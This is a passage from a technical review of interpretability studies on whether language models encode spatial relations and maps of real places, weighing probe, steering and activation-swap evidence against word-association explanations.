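Even so, it may be weaker evidence about the hidden states than it seems. The paper uses the same symbol for these directions as for the probe's weights, and a probe's weights for two relations can point in nearly opposite directions even when the hidden states do not. Suppose the average hidden state is (1, 0.1) for "left" sentences, (1, −0.1) for "right" sentences and (0, 0) for a third relation. The left and right averages are nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.98, so a probe has to magnify the small second coordinate to tell them apart. Weights of (0.5, 5) for left, (0.5, −5) for right and (−1, 0) for the third relation, with a constant of 1 added to the third score, separate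 all three equally well. The weights for left and right have a cosine of −0.98.

English sentences could easily produce this situation, since "to the left of" and "to the right of" differ by one word and share three that the other relations mostly lack. Subtracting what all six relations have in common from their average hidden states, then comparing the results, would show whether the opposition is also present.

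But the wording can't be the whole explanation. In Qwen3-1.7B, some figures for left and right were as low as 0.34 and 0.17 in the full space, and PCA raised these to 0.99 and 0.98. From the figures after PCA alone, the two models would seem to represent left and right in much the same way.

### Do the relations add up?

To test whether spatial relations compose, Tehenan and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each relation, added the averages for pairs such as "above" and "left", and compared each sum with the average for the combined relation, such as "above and left". Over the four diagonal relations in two dimensions, the mean cosine similarity at layer 24 was 0.395 in the full space and 0.993 after PCA.

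The squared cosine between two vectors is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. A cosine of 0.395 therefore means that only about 16 percent of the combined relation's squared length lies along the direction predicted by the sum. PCA removes nearly all of the other 84 percent.

That 16 percent is still far more than chance would give, but, as with the probe, the words could account for it. A sentence that places one object above and to the left of another contains both "above" and "left". If a hidden state carried a trace of each relation word, the combined relation would resemble the sum of its parts, and so would a non-spatial combination such as "old and expensive". The two-sentence prompt about the cup, the table and the book would be a better test, because it does not directly state that the book is above and to the left of the table. One could check whether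 the hidden state has the predicted direction when the model is asked about the book and the table, and compare it with the hidden state from a prompt that uses the same relation words for a different arrangement.

The cosine also ignores length. For "above and left", the angle after PCA is less than one degree, but the predicted and actual points are 7.5 units apart, down from 14.5 before PCA. Nearly all of the remaining gap must be a difference in length, so the sum gives the correct direction but the wrong distance. This matters little here because the study leaves distance out.

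Results in three dimensions are less consistent. After PCA, the cosines between predicted and actual directions range from 0.82 to 0.998, and the two directions for "left and behind" are 34 degrees apart. If "left" and "behind" were perpendicular and equally long, a 45-degree error could make their combination point in the same direction as "left" or "behind" alone.

Static word embeddings would make a useful control. They give each word a single vector, learned from the words that occur near it, which stays the same in every sentence. These vectors can carry information about the world. MPCR Lab's *New Paper* reports that they predict the coordinates of cities and the birth years of historical figures with R² values of 0.71 to 0.87. Nobody seems to have published this control for spatial prepositions. If the static vectors for the six relation words formed the same axes after PCA, then the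 axes in Llama would be no evidence that it had built a layout from the sentence. The static vectors could also fail to form these axes, since "left" and "right" occur in such similar sentences that their vectors may be alike rather than opposite.

### Steering toward a word or toward a place

Of the four findings, only steering bears on whether the model uses these directions. Tehenan and colleagues counted steering as successful if the answer named the added relation. It succeeded 74.3 percent of the time overall, and 100 percent of the time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5 percent of the time for "behind".

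After PCA, "in front" and "behind" are slightly closer to perfect opposites at layer 24 than "above" and "below" are. Yet steering toward "above" or "below" always worked, while steering toward "behind" almost never did. So how close two directions are to opposites is a poor guide to whether they change the model's output. Tehenan and colleagues attribute weak results to relations that take up several tokens, but that doesn't seem to explain the result for "behind", which is a single word.

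They report no success rate for the model without steering, or with a random vector of the same length. The rate without steering matters because some models favor certain answers whatever the prompt says. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) found that two versions of Vicuna, an open model, nearly always answered "left" or "above", and so got exactly half of the questions right. If Llama had a similar habit, steering it toward "left" or "above" would look successful even if the added vector did nothing. Testing a random vector would show whether adding any vector that large disrupts the model enough to change its answer.

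The scoring method also cannot rule out that the added vector only makes a word more likely. Asking several questions about one scene would help settle this. Suppose the prompt is "The book is to the left of the cup. The pen is above the cup." A researcher adds the direction for "right" to the hidden states of the first sentence only, then asks four questions.

| Question | No steering | If the vector only promotes "right" | If the book has moved |
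|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the book relative to the cup? | Left | Right | Right |
| Where is the cup relative to the book? | Right | Right | Left |
| Where is the pen relative to the cup? | Above | Right | Above |
| Where is the pen relative to the book? | Above and right | Above and right | Above and left |

The two explanations predict the same answer to the first question, which is the kind that Tehenan and colleagues asked, but different answers to the second, which is its inverse. The answer to the third question should stay the same, which checks that the vector doesn't affect every spatial question. To answer the fourth, the model must combine the changed relation with one that the researcher didn't change.

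The intervention stops at the end of the first sentence. This matters because an intervention that continued while the model was answering could change the answer directly, without changing anything the model had stored about the book.

Qin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on family relations. They gave a model the statements "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", then replaced the hidden state at the first "Beth" with the hidden state for "Eve" from a prompt about another family. The model then treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter, even though the second statement still named Beth. The edit therefore affected a second relation as well, which a vector that only promotes one word couldn't do. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a model has a single layout, since Qin and colleagues concluded that their models mostly stored pairwise links even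 though they passed.

### Scenes that state no relation between two objects

Song and colleagues avoided several of these problems. They worked with vision-language models, but also used text alone to test the language models these are built on: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. A typical description introduces three objects in a row from left to right, then lists a red circle, a blue square and a green triangle. It never states that the circle is to the left of the square. The description of the scene's mirror image uses exactly the same words in a different order. Other descriptions list the objects from right to left, so an object's place in the list doesn't determine its position either.

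To find out how a model represents "left", the researchers collected the hidden states at each mention of an object and subtracted the average for that type of object, such as all red circles. They then averaged the differences over all objects on the left, and did the same for the other positions. The resulting vectors identified the positions of objects in held-out scenes much better than vectors made from shuffled labels. Neither the words nor their order alone gives the position, so the models must have combined the two.

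Song and colleagues also found that "middle" falls between "left" and "right" when its vector is projected onto the line joining the other two. A coordinate axis would produce this result, but so would many other arrangements. Any point equally far from two others projects to the midpoint between them, even if it is far from the line that joins them. Three unrelated codes at the corners of an equilateral triangle would therefore give the same result. A stricter test would measure how far "middle" lies from the line.

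Their steering experiment is more persuasive. Suppose the red circle is to the left of the blue square and the question is whether the circle is to the left or right of the square. At the words "red circle" in the question, they subtracted the vector for "left" and added the one for "right". At "blue square", they did the opposite. If the model uses these positions, its answer should change from left to right.

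At the most effective layer, the intervention switched the preferred answer in 47 percent of cases for Mistral-7B, 65 percent for Qwen3-8B and 46 percent for Mistral-Nemo. The effects were much weaker with random vectors of the same length, vectors made from shuffled labels and vectors at right angles to the true ones.

The results fit better with a model that compares the two objects' positions than with a vector that merely promotes the word "right". The second explanation is unlikely because the researchers added the change from left to right at one object and its exact reverse at the other, so any general push toward "right" should roughly cancel out. The model also fairly clearly draws those positions from the objects' earlier mentions in the description. When Song and colleagues replaced the hidden states at those mentions with those from the swapped scene, the position information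 at the later mentions in the question also shifted, and some answers changed.

The answer depends on which object is the point of reference as well as on the objects' positions. "Is the circle to the left or right of the square?" and "Is the square to the left or right of the circle?" have opposite answers in the same scene. Song and colleagues found a separate direction that distinguishes the object in question from the reference object. Strengthening it helped the text-only models answer both versions correctly. On descriptions of photographs, Mistral-Nemo's rate of answering both correctly rose from 50.0 to 58.8 percent, and the other two models gained 5.3 and 3.3 percentage points.

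So models of this size can encode the positions of objects in a described scene, and these encoded positions affect their answers, but reliability varies widely. On the artificial scenes, Qwen3-8B answered 86 percent of questions correctly. When the researchers asked each question both ways round, it answered both versions correctly for 72 percent of pairs. Mistral-7B scored 45 and 25 percent, although steering its position vectors also worked in nearly half of the cases tested.

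The scenes had only two or three objects, placed at fixed points on a grid, and the questions covered only left, right, above and below. Song and colleagues also applied the steering within the question, after the model had processed the description, and scored the answer to that question. They didn't test whether moving the red circle this way would also change the model's answer about the circle and the green triangle.

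## Do language models hold a map of real places, or only word associations?

Lyon and Nairobi have real locations, unlike the red circle and the blue square, which had positions only within a prompt. Researchers can therefore check a model's hidden states against an atlas. Several groups have done this and recovered recognizable maps of the world, but they disagree about where those maps come from. A model may arrange places in a common layout, or it may only store which words go with which places, in which case the layout appears when a researcher fits a probe.

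### Geography in word statistics

Text contains a lot of geographic information even when it gives no coordinates. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed that the relative positions of cities can be estimated from statistics about which words occur together. In 2012, Louwerse and Nick Benesh reported that the layout of Middle-earth can be estimated from *The Lord of the Rings* in the same way.

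*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) suggests how language models could learn geography from text. Writers often mention Copenhagen and Malmö together because a bridge connects them, even though they are in different countries. Other towns are mentioned together because they share a municipality or suffered the same natural disaster. Each mention is a weak clue, but a large body of text contains many thousands of them.

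A 2021 study trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities from five language models (two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa, and GPT-2) and from Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings. It scored each probe by how much it reduced the error in kilometers compared with a probe trained on shuffled coordinates. Small neural network probes reduced the error by 67 percent with Word2Vec and by 42 to 59 percent with the language models. With linear probes, only the larger BERT did better than Word2Vec, at 56 percent compared with 50 percent. The probes usually found the right continent, but their average errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 kilometers. The study therefore gave little sign that these language models had learned more geography than static word embeddings.

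### Coordinates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, suspected that those models, which had at most 345 million parameters, were too small. They tested Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world. They ran each name through the model, recorded the hidden state at the name's last token, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from it. They did the same for places in the United States and in New York City. The table gives R² for places left out of the probe's training.

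| Places | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| United States | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Non-linear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking the model for the coordinates before giving the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that Llama-2 has learned "basic ingredients of a world model", but they did not claim to have found a complete one.

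They also described how a probe could produce a map that the model doesn't contain. Suppose the model has one direction for "in Japan", another for "in Argentina" and so on, but stores nothing about where these countries are. The probe's training examples include the coordinates of Japanese and Argentine places, so it can learn to add 138 degrees east for the first direction and 64 degrees west for the second. It then puts every place at the center of its country. When plotted, the points look like a world map, although the probe learned where the countries are from its training examples.

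To test whether the model represents location or only which country a place is in, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on all countries except one and applied them to the missing country. They measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to a target's true position than the target's own prediction was. A perfect prediction scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out of training, which is clearly worse but still far from random. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the center of the map but at the wrong distance. If the model had only a separate direction in its activations for each country, the probe would have had no basis for placing a new one.

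Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence, because the model could also have features for larger regions. A probe trained without Uruguay can still place it roughly if the hidden state encodes that it is Spanish-speaking and in South America. The New York results are consistent with this concern, since a probe for Llama-2-70B trained without one borough scored 0.43 on it, close to random.

They also looked for individual neurons whose weights resembled the probe's directions, and switched off two of them in Llama-2-7B. Switching off the first worsened the model's predictions most on the codes that climate scientists use for tropical climates. When they switched off the second, several of the worst-affected predictions were in sentences that should have ended in "Europe", such as one about Mount Etna. The model therefore uses these neurons, but climate zones and continents are both regional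 categories, so the result doesn't show whether the model has a map or only a set of regions.

### Moving Tokyo toward Buenos Aires

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a place's apparent position in a model changes the model's output about that place. They used two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion.

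Chen and colleagues began with representational similarity analysis. For each of 100 countries, they used Kendall's tau to compare its real distances to the other countries with the distances between hidden states. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The average was between 0.20 and 0.21, depending on the measure of distance. A tau of 0.2 means that the rankings agree on about 60 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. Chen and colleagues considered this result inconclusive.

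Their interventions were more informative. They trained a probe to read coordinates from a middle layer, then changed the hidden state step by step so that the probe's error shrank:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

Here *L* is the difference between the probe's prediction and a target location. If the target is the city's true location, the edit makes the probe's prediction more accurate. Chen and colleagues then passed the edited state through the remaining layers and gave the result to a classifier trained to name the city's country. The classifier's accuracy rose with larger edits toward the true location, fell with edits away from it, and did not change with random noise.

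They also gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the answer.

Finally, Chen and colleagues tested which word GPT-Neo predicted after a prompt that named a city and ended in "is located in the country of". Moving the hidden state toward the true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They suggest that the model was already using its spatial information about as well as it could, which left little room for improvement.

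A difference in the size of the edits could also explain the imbalance. With a linear probe and a squared error, each step toward the target removes a fixed share of the remaining error, while each step away adds the same share. Chen and colleagues took 80 steps. If each step changed the error by 5 percent, moving toward the target would leave less than 2 percent of the original error, while moving away would multiply it by almost 50. The harmful edit may therefore have been far larger than the helpful one, and a large enough change to a hidden state will usually damage the output whatever it encodes. Chen and colleagues describe no random control for this test.

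The Tokyo result has a different problem, which is that a model with no map would produce it too. Return to the model that has only country directions, and let *f* be the direction for a country *c*, with length 1 and at right angles to all the others. Let λ be the country's longitude relative to the average. The probe's longitude direction is then a weighted sum of country directions, and a push to the west subtracts some of it:

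$$w = \sum_c \lambda_c f_c, \qquad h' = h - \alpha w$$

This changes the "in country *c*" part of the hidden state by −αλ. Japan is roughly 100 degrees east of Turkey, and Argentina is roughly 100 degrees west. With Turkey as zero and α = 0.002, the edit lowers "in Japan" by 0.2, leaves "in Turkey" unchanged and raises "in Argentina" by 0.2. On a world map, the changes would shift smoothly from negative in the east to positive in the west. Chen and colleagues found this same pattern, and here it comes entirely from the weights the probe learned.

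The experiments show that when GPT-Neo names a country, it uses some of the information the probe reads. They can't show that this information represents a position, because every question was about countries.

### The same places without a language model

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeats Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static word embeddings in place of Llama-2. It uses the same places, the same training and test split, and the same type of probe. It represents a name such as "Caspian Sea" by averaging the fixed vectors for its words. No network processes the name, so any information the probe finds was already in the word statistics.

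These averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, far above zero but far below Llama-2's score. Ambiguous names put them at a disadvantage, since the vector for "Victoria" mixes an Australian state, a Canadian city, a lake and a queen. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. It learns this vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The table compares the methods on the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. Where a cell has two figures, they are for latitude and longitude.

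| Representation | R² | Correlation within countries | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| fastText, average of the words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

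His laboratory, MPCR Lab, earlier announced higher figures, which probably come from a set of 272 cities that the current version of the study leaves out.

To see what information a probe could use, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors are closer to the names of places farther east, west, north or south. British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" are closer to eastern places, the names of American universities to western places, and "dengue" and "mozambican" to southern places. None of these words describes a position, but for some of them, closeness to a place's name correlates with its latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

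An R² is hard to interpret without this kind of comparison. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe reached an R² of about 0.5 for locations in Manhattan even on a network with random weights.

#### How much is only the country?

A predictor that is given each place's true country, and always outputs the average position of that country's places, reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than every model in the table. It scores this well because countries are far apart compared with their size. For example, Fukuoka and Tokyo are at about 130 and 140 degrees east, and Mendoza and Buenos Aires are at about 69 and 58 degrees west. Guessing 135 degrees east for both Japanese cities and 63.5 degrees west for both Argentine ones gives an R² of 0.997, even though it puts Fukuoka and Tokyo at the same longitude. A model can therefore reach a worldwide R²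 of 0.9 without any information about where places are within their countries.

Barenholtz's figures suggest that the probes mostly recovered this coarse sorting. Within countries, even Llama-2's predictions have a correlation of only 0.36 with true latitude. When he replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to about 0.93, so the differences the probe predicted between places in the same country lowered R² overall.

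But the hidden states contain more local information than the worldwide probe uses. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's hidden states that a place's country could predict, then trained a new probe on what was left. Its correlations within countries were 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, well above the original probe's. They fell to 0.46 and 0.39 when he also removed what the static vectors could predict. So Llama-2 encodes something about where places are within countries, and most of it isn't simply copied from the static vectors.

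Gurnee and Tegmark's figures for the United States support this. All those places are in one country, and the probe for Llama-2-7B still reached an R² of 0.80. Barenholtz did not rerun the analysis on that dataset. State membership could help the probe locate American places, as country membership does for places worldwide. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a whole state, their error score for Llama-2-70B rose from 0.12 to 0.19, which is again far from random.

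#### How much more precise is the language model?

The difference in median error is the best evidence that Llama-2 has something the static vectors lack. Half of Llama-2's predictions fall within 758 kilometers of the true position, compared with 2,448 kilometers for Wikipedia2Vec. Even Pythia-2.8B, which has about the same R² as Wikipedia2Vec, has half the median error. R² depends heavily on the largest mistakes, so Pythia probably places most names fairly well and a few very badly. It therefore seems misleading to say that the static vectors match Pythia.

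Longer vectors explain little of Llama-2's advantage. When Barenholtz reduced its hidden states to 300 components, the same number as in the static vectors, R² fell only from 0.88 to about 0.86. But Llama-2 was trained on about two trillion tokens of text, and Wikipedia2Vec only on Wikipedia, so Llama-2's better estimates could also come from better word associations. In other respects, the comparison favors Wikipedia2Vec, because the researcher specifies which Victoria the name refers to and the list of places came from Wikipedia.

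Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding can't show that language models have a map, but he doesn't claim that they lack one. He tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and he points out that his comparison has no bearing on experiments that edit hidden states. He also regards the static vectors as a lower limit on what word associations can do, because the vectors ignore word order and context.

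### Why word statistics form a map

It may seem a strange coincidence that counting words produces anything like geography. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, offer a mathematical explanation. Their main assumption is that how often two place names occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between the places. The usual measure of this is

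$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where *P* with two subscripts is the probability that names *i* and *j* occur near each other, and *P* with one subscript is the probability of a single name. Static word embeddings in effect compress a table of these scores by keeping the components that account for most of it, much as PCA does. Karkada and colleagues prove that, if the scores depend only on distance, those components are waves.

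#### A ring of towns

Suppose six towns are spaced evenly around a lake. Each town's score with itself is 8, and the score halves with each step around the shore, so it is 4 for neighbors, 2 for towns two steps apart and 1 for towns on opposite shores. These numbers are made up, and only their pattern matters.

A component of the table is a list of six numbers, one for each town, that the table merely rescales. Consider the wave 1, ½, −½, −1, −½, ½, which goes up and down once around the lake. Multiplying the first town's row of scores by this list gives

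$$8(1) + 4(\tfrac12) + 2(-\tfrac12) + 1(-1) + 2(-\tfrac12) + 4(\tfrac12) = 9$$

which is 9 times the first town's value in the wave. The second town's row gives 4.5, which is 9 times its value of ½, and the same factor works for all six. In general, for *n* places on a ring, a wave that goes around *k* times has the factor

$$\lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{n-1} C(d)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k d}{n}\right)$$

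where *C(d)* is the score for two places *d* steps apart. Here the factor is 9 for the slowest wave and only 3 for faster ones. A constant list has a factor of 21, but it is the same for every town, and subtracting the average removes it.

The slowest wave comes in two versions, a cosine and a sine, shifted a quarter of the way around from each other. If we plot each town by its values in these two waves, the towns form a regular hexagon in the right order. The plot is a map of the lake shore, made only from how often people mention the towns together.

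#### A road

Suppose four towns lie along a straight road at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their scores again halve with each unit of distance. The strongest component is −2, −1, 1, 2. Multiplying it by 0.7 gives predicted positions of −1.4, −0.7, 0.7 and 1.4, with an R² of 0.98. A linear probe on these embeddings would therefore predict the towns' positions very accurately, although no one gave the system a position or asked it to infer one.

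The second component is 1, −1, −1, 1, which separates the ends of the road from the middle. The straight road becomes an arch when plotted on both components. Karkada and colleagues predict such curves for any range with two ends, and they found the same bend when they plotted historical years in order.

#### Does real text behave like this?

The exact formulas don't apply to real places, which are not evenly spaced. For the 48 contiguous American states, Karkada and colleagues calculated the components that would result if co-occurrence depended only on the distances between the states' centers. The strongest components vary gradually across the country. The researchers found similar patterns in static word embeddings, text-embedding models and the hidden states of a language model.

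They also removed every direct co-occurrence between the names of the months, which normally form a ring like the towns, and the ring remained. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so other seasonal words carry enough information to rebuild the order. Karkada and colleagues expect the same of geography, and Barenholtz's list of words suggests how it would work. Two towns never mentioned together can still end up close to each other because both often appear near "dengue".

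Their proofs cover static word embeddings. Language models also adjust a word's representation to its context, as when a sentence makes clear that "May" is a month, and the theory doesn't yet explain that. It also doesn't show that language models learn only these statistics. But it weakens the argument that a map in the hidden states is too orderly to have come from word associations, because under the theory, word associations should produce orderly maps.

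### What the missing continents show

Barenholtz also trained probes with an entire continent missing, a harder version of Gurnee and Tegmark's test, which left out countries. For every representation, the probes' predictions for the missing continents were worse than guessing the average position. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. This looks like strong evidence against a map, since a probe reading a real map should still locate places on a continent left out of its training.

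A linear probe can fail on places it wasn't trained on even when a network represents their positions perfectly. For example, a network might represent six places around the equator, at longitudes of −150, −90, −30, 30, 90 and 150 degrees, as points on a circle. A linear probe trained to predict longitude from the last four has an R² of 0.98 on those places. But it predicts 18 for the place at −90 and 102 for the place at −150, missing by 108 and 252 degrees. The probe fails because longitude is not a weighted sum of a point's coordinates on the circle, and the four training places cover too little of the circle for this to show in the training fit.

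With the Americas missing, the median longitude errors in Barenholtz's test were between 142 and 153 degrees for the word vectors and the language models. A linear readout of a round world would be expected to produce errors that large, so they are only weak evidence against a map.

Errors in latitude are harder to explain away, because latitude doesn't wrap around. Llama-2-7B's median latitude error was 6.5 degrees when the probe was trained without Asia, but 34 degrees when it was trained without Europe. A bent layout like the arch could account for some of this, but if the model had one clear north–south direction for all places, a probe trained on four other continents should have put Europe much closer to its true latitude.

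Whether language models represent longitude as a loop is still unclear. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for geography without training a probe. They used a commercial text-embedding model to get vectors for a few pairs of places at opposite geographic extremes. They then subtracted one vector from the other in each pair and ranked other places along the resulting direction. With two pairs and a Google model, the ranking scores correlated with true latitude at 0.80 and with true longitude at 0.94.

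They then ranked cities on the stretch from Tokyo east to Manhattan, where longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific. The correlation with the true order was 0.93, as a loop would produce. But they had entered each city with its country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so the order could partly reflect the country names.

In one case, however, Feuerstein and colleagues' method placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York. They suggest that the statue's many replicas around the world, or the ordinary words "statue" and "liberty", may be responsible. Either explanation means that associations overrode the location.

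### Is a map made of associations still a map?

Some of the disagreement is about the word "map". Craik's test was whether a model shares the relation-structure of the thing it represents, however it acquired that structure. Most people who can place Nairobi on a globe have never been there either. By this standard, a layout that a network learned from word statistics is a map, and the theory of Karkada and colleagues explains how the map forms without giving a reason to doubt that it is one.

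This reply is right, but it proves less than its defenders may want. By the same standard, Wikipedia2Vec, a table of numbers that cannot answer questions, also contains a blurred map of the world. Cognitive maps in Tolman's rats were interesting because the animals could take routes they had never tried. The equivalent for a language model is to use stored positions to work out a distance or direction that no text gave it. Neither a high R² nor a low median error shows that a model does this.

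A usable map can greatly improve how well a small network generalizes. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes a network that receives each city's true coordinates as an extra input to its hidden states. Its score for generalizing beyond the examples in a later round of training rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When the researchers shuffled the coordinates among the cities, each city still had its own consistent code, but the score stayed at 0.17. The gain therefore depended on the coordinates matching the cities' real positions.

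*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related effect in larger models. After fine-tuning with locations given as a continuous code, the models' hidden states formed connected regions across Los Angeles, but those of a text-only model given the coordinates as text did not. The researchers supplied the positions in both experiments, so these results show what networks can do with a map but not whether they learn one from ordinary training on text.

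*Connecting the Dots* (2024) comes closer to testing that. The researchers fine-tuned language models on distances and directions between known cities and five places identified only by numbers. One was Paris, and its training data included only cities at least 2,000 kilometers away. When asked which city a number stood for, the models were right 56 percent of the time on average. The training examples didn't mention French food or the Seine, so the models had to connect the numbers to what they already knew about where Paris is.

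This is hard to explain by word associations, because the number had appeared only with distances and directions. But the five places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and many texts state how far such cities are from one another, so a model could have matched the new distances to ones it had memorized. The models also did worse on distances to cities within 2,000 kilometers, where a map should have helped them most. The researchers think this was probably because the models had trouble producing numbers smaller than those in their training data.

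Testing a model on an invented town would prevent it from matching memorized distances. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) uses a similar setup, with 100 made-up cities in "Atlantis" alongside 5,075 real ones, but its cities have random numbers for names and its models train on pure geometry rather than ordinary text. The same idea could work in a large language model. Researchers would pick a spot with no well-known place nearby and fine-tune the model only on the town's distances to a dozen remote cities. Those distances are enough to fix the town's location without giving the model any information about its language, climate or government.

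The questions should then be about the surroundings, such as which of two towns in the same country is closer, or in which direction the nearest large city lies. If a model only sorts places into regions, it might get the country right but would do little better than chance on these questions. A model that computes from positions should answer most of them correctly, even for neighbors that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

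Researchers could make the test stricter by training a probe on places in other countries, then using the probe's directions to edit the invented town's location, moving it 300 kilometers north within the same country. If the model has a map and uses it, its answers about neighboring towns should all change to fit the new location, while its answer about the country stays the same. The explanation that worked for Tokyo and Buenos Aires would not account for this result, because the edit crosses no border and the probe learned nothing about regions inside that country.

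None of the studies described here has done this. A failure in Llama-2-7B also wouldn't show that larger models would fail. Gurnee and Tegmark's R² within New York City, where knowing the country doesn't help, rose from 0.22 to 0.36 between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, and both models date from 2023.

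## Do models build one overall layout or store separate relations?

A model can learn the positions of real cities in training, but it has to combine the relations stated about a new scene, which it could do either while processing the text or when a question requires it. In what Qin and colleagues call prospective composition, the model assigns each new object a location as soon as the text introduces it, based on everything stated so far. In retrospective composition, it stores each stated relation as a link between two objects and combines the links only when it needs them to answer a question. Only prospective composition produces a single layout before anyone asks a question.

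A model could answer every question correctly using either one overall layout or separate relations, so correct answers don't show which it uses. Qin and colleagues therefore recombined hidden states from different prompts, in what they call mosaic experiments.

### Swapping hidden states between two prompts

Take two prompts that differ in one word:

1. "The table is below the cup. The cup is to the right of the book."
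2. "The table is above the cup. The cup is to the right of the book."

If the table is at (0, 0) and every step is one unit long, the first prompt puts the cup at (0, 1) and the book at (−1, 1), while the second puts the cup at (0, −1) and the book at (−1, −1). The second sentence is the same in both prompts, but a language model computes each hidden state from all the text so far, so the hidden states for "is to the right of the book" can still differ.

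A researcher copies those hidden states from the second prompt into the first. If the model stores links, the copied states contain only the relation between the cup and the book, which is the same in both prompts, so the answers shouldn't change. If the model stores locations, the copied states place the book at (−1, −1), while the cup keeps its location of (0, 1) from the first prompt.

| Question after the swap | If the model stores links | If the model stores locations |
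|---|---|---|
| Where is the book relative to the table? | Above and to the left | Below and to the left |
| Where is the book relative to the cup? | To the left | Below and to the left |

The second question is especially useful because both prompts state the answer explicitly, so a model that stores links should still answer it correctly after the swap.

### Mostly links, with exceptions

Qin and colleagues ran this test on 14 kinds of relation, including family trees, company hierarchies, ages, compass directions, gene networks and logical equivalence. Each prompt stated two relations among three entities. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually inferred the unstated relation, even when the researchers replaced ordinary names with random three-letter strings.

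In the family version, the first prompt was "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", which makes Carol Alice's granddaughter. The second began "Alice has mother Beth", which makes Carol Alice's sister. After Qin and colleagues copied the hidden states for "has daughter Carol" from the second prompt into the first, the models generally still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter, as expected if they store links. The researchers found similar results for the other kinds of relation and in all 11 models.

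The clearest exception came from running the same swap in the opposite direction in Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. Some answers followed the prompt that had supplied the hidden states, while others followed the prompt that had received them. The swap also disrupted the model's answer about whether Beth is Carol's mother, even though both prompts state that she is. This question corresponds to the one about the book and the cup. Qin and colleagues point out that stored locations would explain the disruption more naturally than the copied hidden states carrying a duplicate of the link between Alice and Beth.

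Llama-3.1-70B also deviated in one case, with the swap in its original direction. When the researchers plotted that model's hidden states, those at the second "daughter" depended on both stated relations, while those at "Carol" depended mainly on the latest one. The models may store both links and locations, at least for families. Qin and colleagues don't know why a model uses links for some questions and locations for others.

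### Attaching names to links

A stored link is useful only if the model can identify which objects it connects. This is called the binding problem. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models attach the same abstract label to things that belong together. If a prompt puts a cup in box A and a pen in box B, the model would add one label to the hidden states for the cup and box A, and another to those for the pen and box B. When asked about box B, it would retrieve the item with the matching label. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the stored vectors for two items, the model still paired them correctly, so it was not relying on where the items appeared in the text.

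The labels seem to reflect order of mention. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identifies a part of the hidden states that mainly encodes whether an item came first, second or third, and reports that changing it affects binding. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which is about images, describes this reliance on order as a common finding for text. However, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that relying on order worked well for items near the beginning or end of a text but became unreliable in the middle, where other mechanisms gave a sharper signal.

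*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods can recover two numbers from the hidden states of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one for the entity and one for the type of relation. These numbers work like the row and column of a table. A model with such a table can look up what the text stated about each object without a layout of the scene.

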